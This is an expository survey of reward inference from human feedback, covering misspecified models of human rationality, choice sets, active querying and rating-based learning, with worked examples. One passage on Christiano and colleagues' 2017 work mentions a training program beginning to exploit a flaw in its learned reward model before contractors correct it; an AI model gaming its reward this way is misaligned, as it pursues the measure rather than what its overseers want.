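An action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. A state is worth as much as its best action. Each flaw changes one part of this calculation.

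| Flaw | Part that changes | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Choice of the best action | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities of outcomes | Treats the likeliest outcome as nearly certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities of outcomes | Overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Loss aversion | Rewards | Feels losses more than gains, and large amounts less than in proportion |
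| Fixation on peaks | Sum over time | Goes for the best single moment instead of the best total |
| Short sight (three versions) | Weight of the future | Neglects later rewards |

The main tests used 20 small random environments with 64 candidate rewards each. At first the learner knew both the type of flaw and its strength. After 30 steps of observation, every flaw except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner learned more about the reward than it did from a flawless planner. Optimism was the most informative flaw. At extreme strengths, many flaws made the reward harder to infer.

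A person's flaws can help the learner infer their reward, because a flawless planner often does the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. After watching them, the learner gave the true weight a probability of about 25% (a geometric average), no better than guessing. The probability rose to 50% with drivers who planned only three steps ahead. Among these drivers, the learner could identify those who cared most about speed because they left the road to overtake.

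Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. That seems premature, since the benefit depends on the learner knowing the flaw. When the learner instead assumed ordinary noisy rationality, its inferences became far worse, and this effect was much larger than the differences between flaws. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

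### A short-sighted walker

In one of their examples, a simulated person walks on a five-by-five frozen lake with holes in the ice. There is one prize at the top and one at the bottom, each worth between 0 and 4. Suppose the top prize is worth 4. A flawless planner goes around the hole to the top whether the bottom prize is worth 1 or 0. A person who looks only five steps ahead settles for the bottom prize if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A learner given this planning limit can therefore distinguish the two rewards.

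Now suppose the person looks only four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom prize from the starting square and walk to it. A learner that assumes noisy rationality interprets this as a choice made with both prizes in view, and infers that the bottom one can't be worth much less than the top one.

We can roughly estimate the damage by ignoring slips on the ice and treating the walk as one choice between 4 and 1. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues set the assumed β to 10. At that value, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the walker's choice a probability of about one in ten trillion under the true reward, compared with 50% if the prizes were equal. If the learner began with 4% on each of the 25 candidate rewards, it has now almost ruled out the true one, so its beliefs are less accurate than before it observed the choice.

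The learner doesn't need a perfect model to avoid this. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right type of flaw but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that assumed steep discounting when the person actually looked a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round.

Hong and colleagues simulated similar flaws but reached a milder conclusion, probably because they increased each flaw gradually from zero. Their simulated people chose between a distant goal and a nearby waypoint worth 1. Some underestimated how often they would drift off course and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. Other tests simulated a spacecraft pilot who misjudged the engines and one who was still learning to fly. In all these tests, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally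 with the gap between the person and the assumed model. The two sets of results are compatible because the walker on the ice is far from the assumed model.

A learner can also infer rewards without a model of the person's mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards behind them. With enough data, this works as well as any method can, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. However, training requires the true rewards, which a simulator can supply but which are unknown for real people.

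### Guessing β too high or too low

The noisy-rationality model doesn't specify a value for β, and many researchers set it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this assumption harms reward inference from demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands. Their simulated people walked across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depended on the colours. One learner assumed a β of 1, another knew the true value, and a third estimated it from 20 practice responses in which the person followed a reward that the learner knew. Each learner then inferred a new reward from five responses.

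The learner that estimated β did about as well as the one that knew it. The learner that assumed 1 did much worse when the person was less reliable than that, but hardly worse when the person was more reliable. (Its reward values were less accurate in the second case too, but they led to almost equally good routes.)

A short proof provides part of the explanation. Suppose a person picks an option with reward r when the best option has reward r + g. The formula for noisily rational choice gives the probability of this mistake as exp(β · r) divided by a sum that includes exp(β · (r + g)). Under the true reward, the mistake therefore has a probability of at most exp(−βg), a bound that falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

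In the coffee example, suppose the cautious reward is the true one, so the detour scores 2 higher than the direct route. Someone answers the same question four times, picking the detour three times and the direct route once by mistake. The learner compares the true reward with an alternative that scores the routes equally (w = 1.5). Under the alternative, any particular sequence of four answers has a probability of 1 in 16.

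| Assumed β | Probability of the mistake under the true reward | What the four answers favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | The true reward, by 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 12% | The true reward, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.8% | The rival, by 3.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.005% | The rival, by about 1,400 to 1 |

A correct answer can at most double the odds in favour of the true reward, because its probability is 50% under the rival reward and can't exceed 100% under the true one, but a mistake can lower them without limit. This is why assuming a high β is risky and assuming a low one is fairly safe. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes.

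This only seems to conflict with the proofs in which a wrong β just stretches or shrinks the reward. Villin and colleagues require the rescaled reward to stay within the range the learner allows, and in Ghosal's grids all candidate rewards had the same overall size. The learner couldn't shrink the reward to fit an unreliable person, so the error could only distort the proportions between the colours' rewards. It also had just five responses to learn from.

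Later work supports the advice to guess β low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer type of learner with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, combining four true values of β with four assumed ones. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed that the person was less reliable than they were. Across the whole test, a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

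The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. In Ghosal's simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were better when people were very noisy. Someone who demonstrates almost at random will usually pick one of the many routes that reveal little, while a comparison can leave those routes out. This is evidence against the rule of thumb that a learner should start with demonstrations and use comparisons for fine adjustment. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of the task its own β, which is high for features that the robot has asked the person to watch and low for the rest.

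### Mistakes that a low β can't absorb

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic flaws. Estimating β helped when the person was short-sighted or fixated on peak rewards. For a person with both flaws, it cut the loss from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible route and 1 is moving at random. A learner with a perfect model of the person got 0.05. Estimating β made no difference with optimistic people. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so estimates from known rewards did little to predict the right β for a new one, and strongly optimistic behaviour didn't resemble noisy rationality under any reward.

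Even random mistakes can violate the model's assumptions if they don't depend on how hard the question is. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses one simulated teacher that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and so errs mostly on close calls, and another that gives the wrong answer 10% or 15% of the time, however obvious the right one is. No reward can explain the second teacher's mistakes on easy questions. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 10, the formula predicts about one such mistake in 22,000 answers. Mistakes tied to some feature of the behaviour can be even harder to detect. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm designed to filter out evenly spread errors could miss them.

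When most of the raters' choices share the same bias, lowering β does not help. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) took thousands of test questions about well-known biases and paired the best answer to each with one that shows the bias. They trained a language model on the preferences of simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Training cut the share of questions the model answered correctly from 42.4% to about 1.7%, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

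Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 75% of raters prefer the biased answer, its fitted score is higher than the other answer's by ln 3 / β, or about 1.1 / β. Lowering β widens this gap, and no positive value of β reverses it.

Horter and colleagues got much better results by giving each response its own β. A second language model estimated how likely it was that the rater's choice reflected a bias, and suspicious choices got a low β. For example, one sound choice with a β of 0.9 outweighs three biased choices with a β of 0.1 each, which total only 0.3. The trained model was then right 67.6% of the time. This improvement comes from the second model's ability to recognise biases rather than from the raters. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the second model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four on which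 it was close to guessing.

### Options the person never had

All these learners had a correct list of the options open to the person. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) dropped that condition in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys a pack of peanuts after overlooking a cheaper one, and a robot wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

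The simulations used four grids with patches of lava. The simulated person took the best route on their own list of options, while the learner assumed a different list. The loss below measures the harm as the true return the robot gave up compared with a learner that had the right list, so it can be negative when a wrong list happens to help. Each row averages 24 cases.

| Options the learner assumes | Was the best route open to the person? | Average loss |
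|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the real ones and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to the robot's route. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns a harmful mix-up into an equally helpful one. The last row differs, with a worst-case loss of 24.7.

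In one case from that row, the learner inferred the opposite of the truth. The person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list left out the worse route and included shorter, safer ones that the person couldn't take. The chosen route was the longest on that list and had the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person liked both long routes and lava. When the list also contained the worse route, the learner still inferred that the person liked long routes, but it correctly inferred that the person disliked lava.

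Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, so that real options are less likely to be missing. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a short one. In their example, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick and tries to keep a coffee cup upright, but spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the user could have made any movement will infer that the user wanted to spill it. They prove that, if a person always picks the best available option, the robot can become certain of a wrong reward when the list is too long, but at worst learns nothing when it is too short.

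The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The spilled coffee belongs in the fourth row of the table, where the person never had access to the best option, and a long list of options does harm there too. In both papers, the danger comes from the learner assuming that the person had good options they did not have. A long list is reasonable for a skilled person who overlooks little, and a short one for somebody struggling with a joystick.

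Waiting for the person to demonstrate every movement they can make takes too long. If the person can only tilt the cup or turn it over, and has a β of 5, the chance of seeing it turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore build the list of possible movements from the demonstrations they have, adding versions with small errors or with fewer or steadier joystick movements. In their tests with four simulated tasks and ten students, this recovered the intended reward better than assuming that every movement was possible.

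### Mistakes chosen by the programmer

A simulation shows how much harm a wrong assumption does if people have a certain flaw, but not whether they have it. Researchers can also model the same flaw in opposite ways. To simulate short-sighted comparisons, Ghosal and colleagues gave less weight to what happens later in a clip, whereas B-Pref, a standard set of simulated teachers by Lee and others, gives less weight to what happens earlier. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts the B-Pref teachers. Both versions are plausible, and only experiments with people can show which is closer to how they judge.

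Simulating stop commands requires a similar guess about when a person would stop the robot. Ghosal's simulated person picks the moment when the total reward is highest, with some noise, whereas the simulated person in *MAVRL* (2026) becomes more likely to stop the robot as its losses add up.

The programmer also knows things that no learner could find out. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulates panels in which some experts have a β of 1 and others have a β of −1, which makes the second group tend to prefer the worse option. Only the programmer can tell a panel of three reliable experts and one contrary one from a panel of one reliable expert and three contrary ones with the opposite reward. A developer with four real raters has to assume that most of them are reliable.

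*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared simulated ratings with those of real people. The people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar returns, but the simulated raters did not. The robots trained on human ratings still performed almost as well as those trained on simulated ones.

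## Experiments on learning from few comparisons

A comparison has only two possible answers, so it gives the learner at most one bit of information, while a reward model is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters or more. Even so, two early experiments trained simulated robots with a few hundred comparisons, or with a ranking of about a dozen poor attempts. Later work has tried to use fewer answers by choosing the questions carefully, mostly in tests with simulated teachers.

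### Short clips and ranked failures

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't compare them. Each answer took 3–5 seconds on average.

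While the program practised to maximise the reward that the reward model predicted, contractors compared pairs of clips from this practice, and the reward model kept training on all their answers so far. Because the clips came from the program's latest attempts, the contractors could correct the program when it began to exploit a flaw in the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers for each of eight robotics tasks, which at 3–5 seconds each is about an hour of work or less. Between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the games and robotics tasks, and people judged less than 1% of what the programs did. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that task. Using short clips helped reduce the time each comparison took. The researchers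 collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments, which had asked people to compare whole attempts, in less than ten times the human time.

They assumed that the contractors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the total reward in each clip, except that one answer in ten was random, however easy the question. This limits the damage that a mistaken answer can do. In the earlier example with four answers, one of them mistaken, a learner that assumed a β of 5 favoured the wrong reward by about 1,400 to 1. A learner that also allows for 10% random answers never gives any answer a probability below 5%, and it favours the wrong reward by only about 1.5 to 1.

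In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) present T-REX, a method that learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. T-REX trains a reward model to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher return, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Nobody has to answer questions during training. The policy often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

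For example, suppose a clumsy colleague steers the coffee robot on three trips that spend six, four and two seconds within reach of the person at the desk, and ranks them in that order from worst to best. A method that assumes near-optimal demonstrations has to find a reward under which all three trips are near-optimal, whereas T-REX only needs one that reproduces the ranking, such as a penalty for each second within reach. Under that penalty, a trip that never comes within reach would score higher than all three, although nobody has demonstrated one. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which fits any unranked demonstration.

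The method assumes that what makes some poor attempts better than others will still matter for performance beyond the best attempt. If the colleague's better trips were also the faster ones, the ranking would fit a preference for speed equally well, and the robot might rush past the desk.

T-REX also gets many training pairs from a small ranking. Nine demonstrations give only 36 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut random stretches of 50 steps from demonstrations 1,000 steps long, and assumed that the stretch from the higher-ranked demonstration was better. This is sometimes false, since a good demonstration can begin badly, but it gave them 5,000 training pairs. They report that the method tolerates considerable noise in the ranking. It even works when the demonstrations are ranked only by the order in which a gradually improving learner produced them. In the robotics tests, however, the researchers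 ranked the demonstrations by their true returns, with no human judgments. These demonstrations were the worst 9 to 40 attempts of a program that was learning the task from the true reward.

### Choosing the next question

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of people's answers, then asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to asking the question with the highest expected value of information, and in some tasks it made the results worse. Many later methods of active querying use a related measure, expected information gain.

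1. Keep a distribution over rewards, usually as a sample of possible rewards that fit the answers so far.
2. For each question that could come next, predict the answer under every sampled reward and calculate the expected information gain.
3. Ask the question with the highest gain.
4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule and start again.

The gain from a question Q is

gain(Q) = H(answer to Q) − average over rewards r of H(answer to Q if r is true).

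H is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. If one answer has probability p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first entropy term is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because people make mistakes. The difference equals the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

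The coffee robot again has two candidate rewards, cautious and hasty, and β is 1. The table shows the gain from each of four possible questions. The long loop is from the earlier example, and the mirror-image detour is exactly as good as the original.

| Question | Chance of "detour" if cautious | Chance of "detour" if hasty | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Part due to mistakes (bits) | Gain (bits) |
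|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour or direct route? | 88% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Detour or long loop? | 95% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Detour or its mirror image? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Detour or direct route, after two answers of "detour" | 88% | 12% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

The learner gains nothing from the long loop because both rewards predict the same answer. The last row repeats the first question, but the learner now assigns a 98% probability to the cautious reward being the true one. It can already predict the answer fairly well, so asking a third time brings less than a tenth of the original gain.

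A question whose answer is unpredictable can also be uninformative. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a program that learns which words people find positive. Nobody can predict whether someone will call the word "table" positive or negative, because the word is neutral, so the answer would reveal little about the person's taste. The second term of the formula keeps the learner from wasting questions on such words.

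Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, show the same effect in their reward model. If the model gives one answer a probability of p, the size of the update depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%. This factor stays small even if the unlikely answer comes up. That protects the model from people's mistaken answers to easy questions, but it also makes the model slow to correct predictions that are confident and wrong.

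### Counting the questions

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated a situation in which each question takes a lot of effort to answer. A person wearing an assistive device, such as a powered exoskeleton, walks with one setting and says whether it was better than the last one. The learner has to work out at the same time how each setting affects the person (the effort of walking, for instance) and which effects the person prefers.

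One experiment measured how many questions a learner needed before it correctly predicted 90% of the preferences of 30 simulated users. It needed 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when chosen by expected information gain, and 413 with the paper's own method. That method scores a setting by how much trying it should reduce uncertainty about the whole group of other settings that the learner can't yet rank above or below the current one for that user.

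Park and Collins allow two minutes per question, so their method saves 18 hours compared with random questions but still takes almost 14 hours per user. The number of questions depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. The test included many pairs whose two options were almost equally good, and without these about 50 questions were enough, which would take an hour and 40 minutes. The easier test seems more relevant for most purposes, since a user loses little when the learner confuses two settings of nearly equal value.

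Questions chosen by information gain did worse than random ones when users' rewards depended on the largest number of outcomes that Park and Collins tried, rather than the usual eight. They suggest that in such a large space, the sampled rewards differ most in regions far from any data, so the learner asks its questions there. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about sharply increased the errors, while adding irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm.

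The number of questions can also be a poor measure of the work involved. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared three kinds of question in the task with positive and negative words. They simulated the answers from real people's scores but timed real people to learn how long each kind takes. The last column shows the number of questions multiplied by the time per question.

| Question | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Seconds per answer | Total time |
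|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word positive or negative? | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Which of these four words is the most positive (or negative), and which label does it get? | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank these four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only about 42%, which makes it slightly slower than picking one word out of four. A learner that maximises information per question would choose ranking even if another type of question gave more information per second. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues built a version that maximises information per second instead, and it cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

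### Asking about what the demonstrator neglected

A learner can start from a few demonstrations and use comparisons to learn what they don't show. This can go wrong if the person demonstrating overlooked something. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee may carefully avoid the laptop on the table but forget about the person sitting next to it. The learner gives equal weight to the careful and careless parts of the demonstration, so it must use its first questions to correct what it learned from the careless part.

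Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this by sorting the task's features into three groups before asking anything. To find the neglected features, they use their earlier method, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, assuming that people control the features they are attending to and let the others drift. To find features that don't matter at all, such as the distance to an apple on the table, they describe the task to a language model, ask it ten times whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary, and take the majority answer.

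The learner then builds its starting beliefs about the weight of each feature as follows.

- For features that the person demonstrated well, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible, within a limit on the overall size of the weights.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero, and the more often the language model called the feature irrelevant, the firmer this assumption is.

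The learner then chooses questions by expected information gain, as before. Nearly all its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so without further instruction it picks pairs of movements that differ in those features.

The robot can also explain each question by telling the person which feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asking them to focus on it. As in the earlier method, each feature has its own β. The learner sets β to zero for every feature that the explanation doesn't mention, so the answer counts as evidence only about the feature mentioned.

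Merker and colleagues first tested this in simulation with two scenes, a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and one carrying a cup of coffee. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the features that mattered. The score was the true reward of the 20 movements that the learner rated highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and ignored features, the new starting beliefs beat standard active querying by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated person had ignored the distance to the bystander and the direction in which the utensil pointed.

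Much of the improvement seems to come from discarding misleading beliefs. A version that only corrected the irrelevant features did better than standard querying but not as well as the full method. However, if the method misclassifies a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards good information and starts from a worse position.

In simulations where the person had neglected one feature, the explanations helped with the first few questions, but then the results got worse. The simulated person took the instruction literally and ignored every other feature, so the answers never showed how to balance the neglected feature against the others. The learner became more certain that the neglected feature mattered, and because the overall size of the weights was limited, the other weights shrank.

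Twelve people then took part in a study with the coffee scene. The researchers told them the four goals (keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both the laptop and the person) and showed them three good movements. Each participant completed four conditions, with the standard or the new starting beliefs and with or without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten questions for a robot whose demonstrations did not account for the laptop and ten for one whose demonstrations did not account for the person.

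Both changes improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each). They helped about equally when used alone, and using them together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found questions with an explanation easier to answer, and the explanations lowered the average workload score from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100, but participants did not clearly prefer any of the four conditions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

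The results are strong for such a small study, but the researchers made the task easier than it would be in practice. A program, rather than the participants, produced the demonstrations, with exactly one feature ignored. The learner also received the correct sorting of features instead of having to detect it. The participants worked towards goals the researchers had set, so the study shows how well people can convey a reward they have been given. People with their own goals may not have decided how much a spilled coffee matters compared with a wet laptop, and an explanation that mentions the laptop could influence their decision.

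### From simulated answers to real ones

Zhou and Biyik tested active querying with both simulated and human answers. They gave each learner 60 questions on each of 12 tasks, including simulated running, maze navigation and twirling a pen with a robot hand. The simulated rater made mistakes on 5–15% of questions. They compared five ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty about the reward, each with random questions and with questions chosen by information gain. Choosing questions by information gain clearly helped three of the five and made no difference to the fourth. The advantage for the fifth, their own method, was too small to be sure of (p = 0.077), but that method predicted the answers at least as well as the others.

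They then repeated the test with answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd workers wanted different things, which would explain the result because their method is designed for a single person. Suppose six workers in ten prefer the detour and four prefer the direct route. Ten answers then favor the detour by two on average, which gives the learner as much evidence as two agreeing answers from one person. The learner chose each question using a much higher estimate of how informative the answer would be, because it treated any disagreement as mistakes made at a known rate. It also ends up assigning 98% probability to a reward that four workers in ten would reject. But the workers may also have made mistakes that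 the formula doesn't describe, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In the studies by Merker and by Christiano, where the learner did learn a lot from few human answers, the researchers had told everyone what counted as good. Active querying may therefore carry over best to tasks with an agreed goal, or to a single user whose answers the learner doesn't mix with anyone else's. Even then, better predictions don't guarantee better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik trained policies using their reward models from the simulated answers, and the policies performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward.

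Learning more from each comparison can also reduce the number needed. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, so their response times could show how much better the chosen option is. Because some people are faster than others, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) compares response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from the same rater, and uses only their order. If a rater chose A over B in one second and C over D in three, the reward model learns a larger reward gap between A and B than between C and D. With simulated response times, this method needed only 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

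The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from MultiPref, a collection of 227 crowd workers' preferences between language-model answers. One likely reason is that the workers also had to state how strong their preference was, judge several separate qualities and justify their choice, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. Using the workers' stated preference strength, "slight" or "clear", raised the score on a standard test of reward models by only 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

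Agreement between raters worked better. Four workers had judged every pair in MultiPref, and when the model learned wider gaps for the pairs on which they agreed more, its score rose by 3.0 points. It matched the ordinary fit with about 30% fewer pairs. This saves work only if a developer already planned to collect several judgements on each pair. A developer who would otherwise ask one rater about each pair would need 280 answers (four on each of 70 pairs) instead of 100.

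## Experiments on learning from ratings

Someone who prefers one behaviour to another may still think both are terrible. A rating shows whether they think a behaviour is good, and it can also carry more information than a comparison, which gives one bit. A rating scale with n classes gives up to log₂ n bits, which is 1.58 for three classes and 2.32 for five.

A rating gives the most information only when all the classes are equally common, but early in training nearly everything a robot does is bad. If a rater calls 90% of the clips bad, 5% neutral and 5% good, a rating gives only 0.57 bits on average, less than a well-chosen comparison gives.

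Ratings also order clips that the rater never saw side by side. If someone spreads 100 ratings evenly over five classes, the differences in rating order 4,000 pairs of clips, while 100 comparisons directly order only 100 pairs. But the 4,000 pairs depend on the rater's standards staying the same from the first clip to the last, and a single misjudged clip can put as many as 80 of them in the wrong order. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees both clips together. People who rate language models sometimes contradict their own earlier scores.

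### Sorting predicted returns into classes

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to predict which rating class a person will choose for a clip.

1. The reward model predicts the return of every clip that the person has rated.
2. The learner rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. It sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many clips as the person put there. If a colleague calls five coffee trips bad, three neutral and two good, the first boundary lies halfway between the fifth- and sixth-lowest predicted returns, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth.
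4. It calculates how probable each class is for each clip, and adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual ratings more probable.

Because of the third step, the learner doesn't need to know in advance how strict a rater is; a harsh rater gets a wider "bad" class.

For the fourth step, let R be a clip's rescaled return, and let class i lie between the boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁. Then

P(class i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)),

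where the sum runs over all classes j. If R lies between the boundaries of class i, the exponent is positive for that class and negative for the others, so class i is the most probable. The number k plays a role like that of β, since a larger k makes ratings on the wrong side of a boundary less likely. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up, over all clips, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's rating.

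The table shows these probabilities for boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with k = 30.

| Rescaled return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/6 (midpoint of "bad") | 96.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 20.8% | 78.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 (midpoint of "neutral") | 3.3% | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Suppose the colleague rated a trip neutral and the model predicts a return of 0.4. "Neutral" is already the most likely class under the model, but the loss keeps falling until the predicted return reaches 0.5. Training therefore moves the predicted return of every neutral trip towards 0.5, even if the colleague thinks some of them were much better than others.

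With these boundaries, the formula puts the highest probability at the midpoint only for the middle class, although White and colleagues write that it does so for every class. A "bad" rating is most probable at 0, so bad trips move towards the bottom of the scale, and good trips likewise move towards the top. Within each of the three classes, trips move towards a single value, and the differences between them shrink. White and colleagues accept that their reward is less refined than one learned from comparisons, and suggest using ratings for quick early learning and comparisons for the details.

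### Ratings and comparisons in the same half hour

With simulated raters, the best number of classes depended on the task. In a two-legged walker task with 1,000 answers, ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. In a four-legged robot task with 2,000 answers, ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons, but more classes made the results worse. One of the researchers also rated clips of a running robot called Cheetah on scales with two to eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, although each scale was tested in only three runs.

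White and colleagues then recruited 20 people with no experience of these tasks. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a simulated swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order, on clips lasting one or two seconds. The ratings had only two classes, like thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

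Ratings did as well as or better than comparisons in the running and swimming tasks. The backflip had no score, so the researchers watched the best result from each method and preferred the one trained on ratings. Results depended heavily on who gave the ratings. One person's ratings left Cheetah with a final score below −10, while most other participants got it above 20. Ratings had a clearer lead when the researchers compared only the three best participants in each task, but this is weak evidence because they picked those participants afterwards.

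Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took about 62% longer. Each comparison covers two clips, so participants got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing and 14.0 when rating. They found comparisons more demanding and discouraging but liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were harder.

The study supports the claim that ratings are quick and fairly pleasant to give. But it can't show whether ordinary people benefit from a finer scale, because it used only two classes, and a two-class rating gives at most 1 bit, the same as a comparison.

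Unlike a comparison, a label such as "bad" can also be used to push the policy directly away from low-rated behaviour. *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) does this, most strongly for the lowest class, while still using the ratings to train the reward model.

### Ranking one clip from each class

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* drops the boundaries and uses only the order of the classes. At each step, its method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), draws one clip at random from every class, predicts each clip's return and ranks the clips by predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its rating.

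Ordinary ranks would make training impossible, because a small change in a predicted return usually leaves all the ranks unchanged, which gives no indication of which way to adjust. R4 therefore uses a differentiable sort, which produces "soft" ranks that are close to the ordinary ones but change smoothly with the returns.

Suppose the colleague rates three coffee trips 0, 1 and 2, and the model gives them soft ranks of 0.2, 1.6 and 1.2. The loss is

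[(0.2 − 0)² + (1.6 − 1)² + (1.2 − 2)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.64) / 3 ≈ 0.35.

Nearly all of it comes from the second and third trips, which the model ranks in the wrong order. Training lowers the predicted return of the second trip and raises that of the third until the third is higher. Two trips with the same rating never appear in the same draw, so the loss doesn't push their predicted returns closer together.

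R4's developers prove that this loss is complete and minimal. It is complete because every reward that ranks all higher-rated clips above all lower-rated ones achieves the lowest possible loss, so R4 never rules out the rater's true reward. It is minimal because no other reward achieves that loss. White's method isn't complete, since the true reward may spread the neutral trips out, while the loss is lower when they are bunched together.

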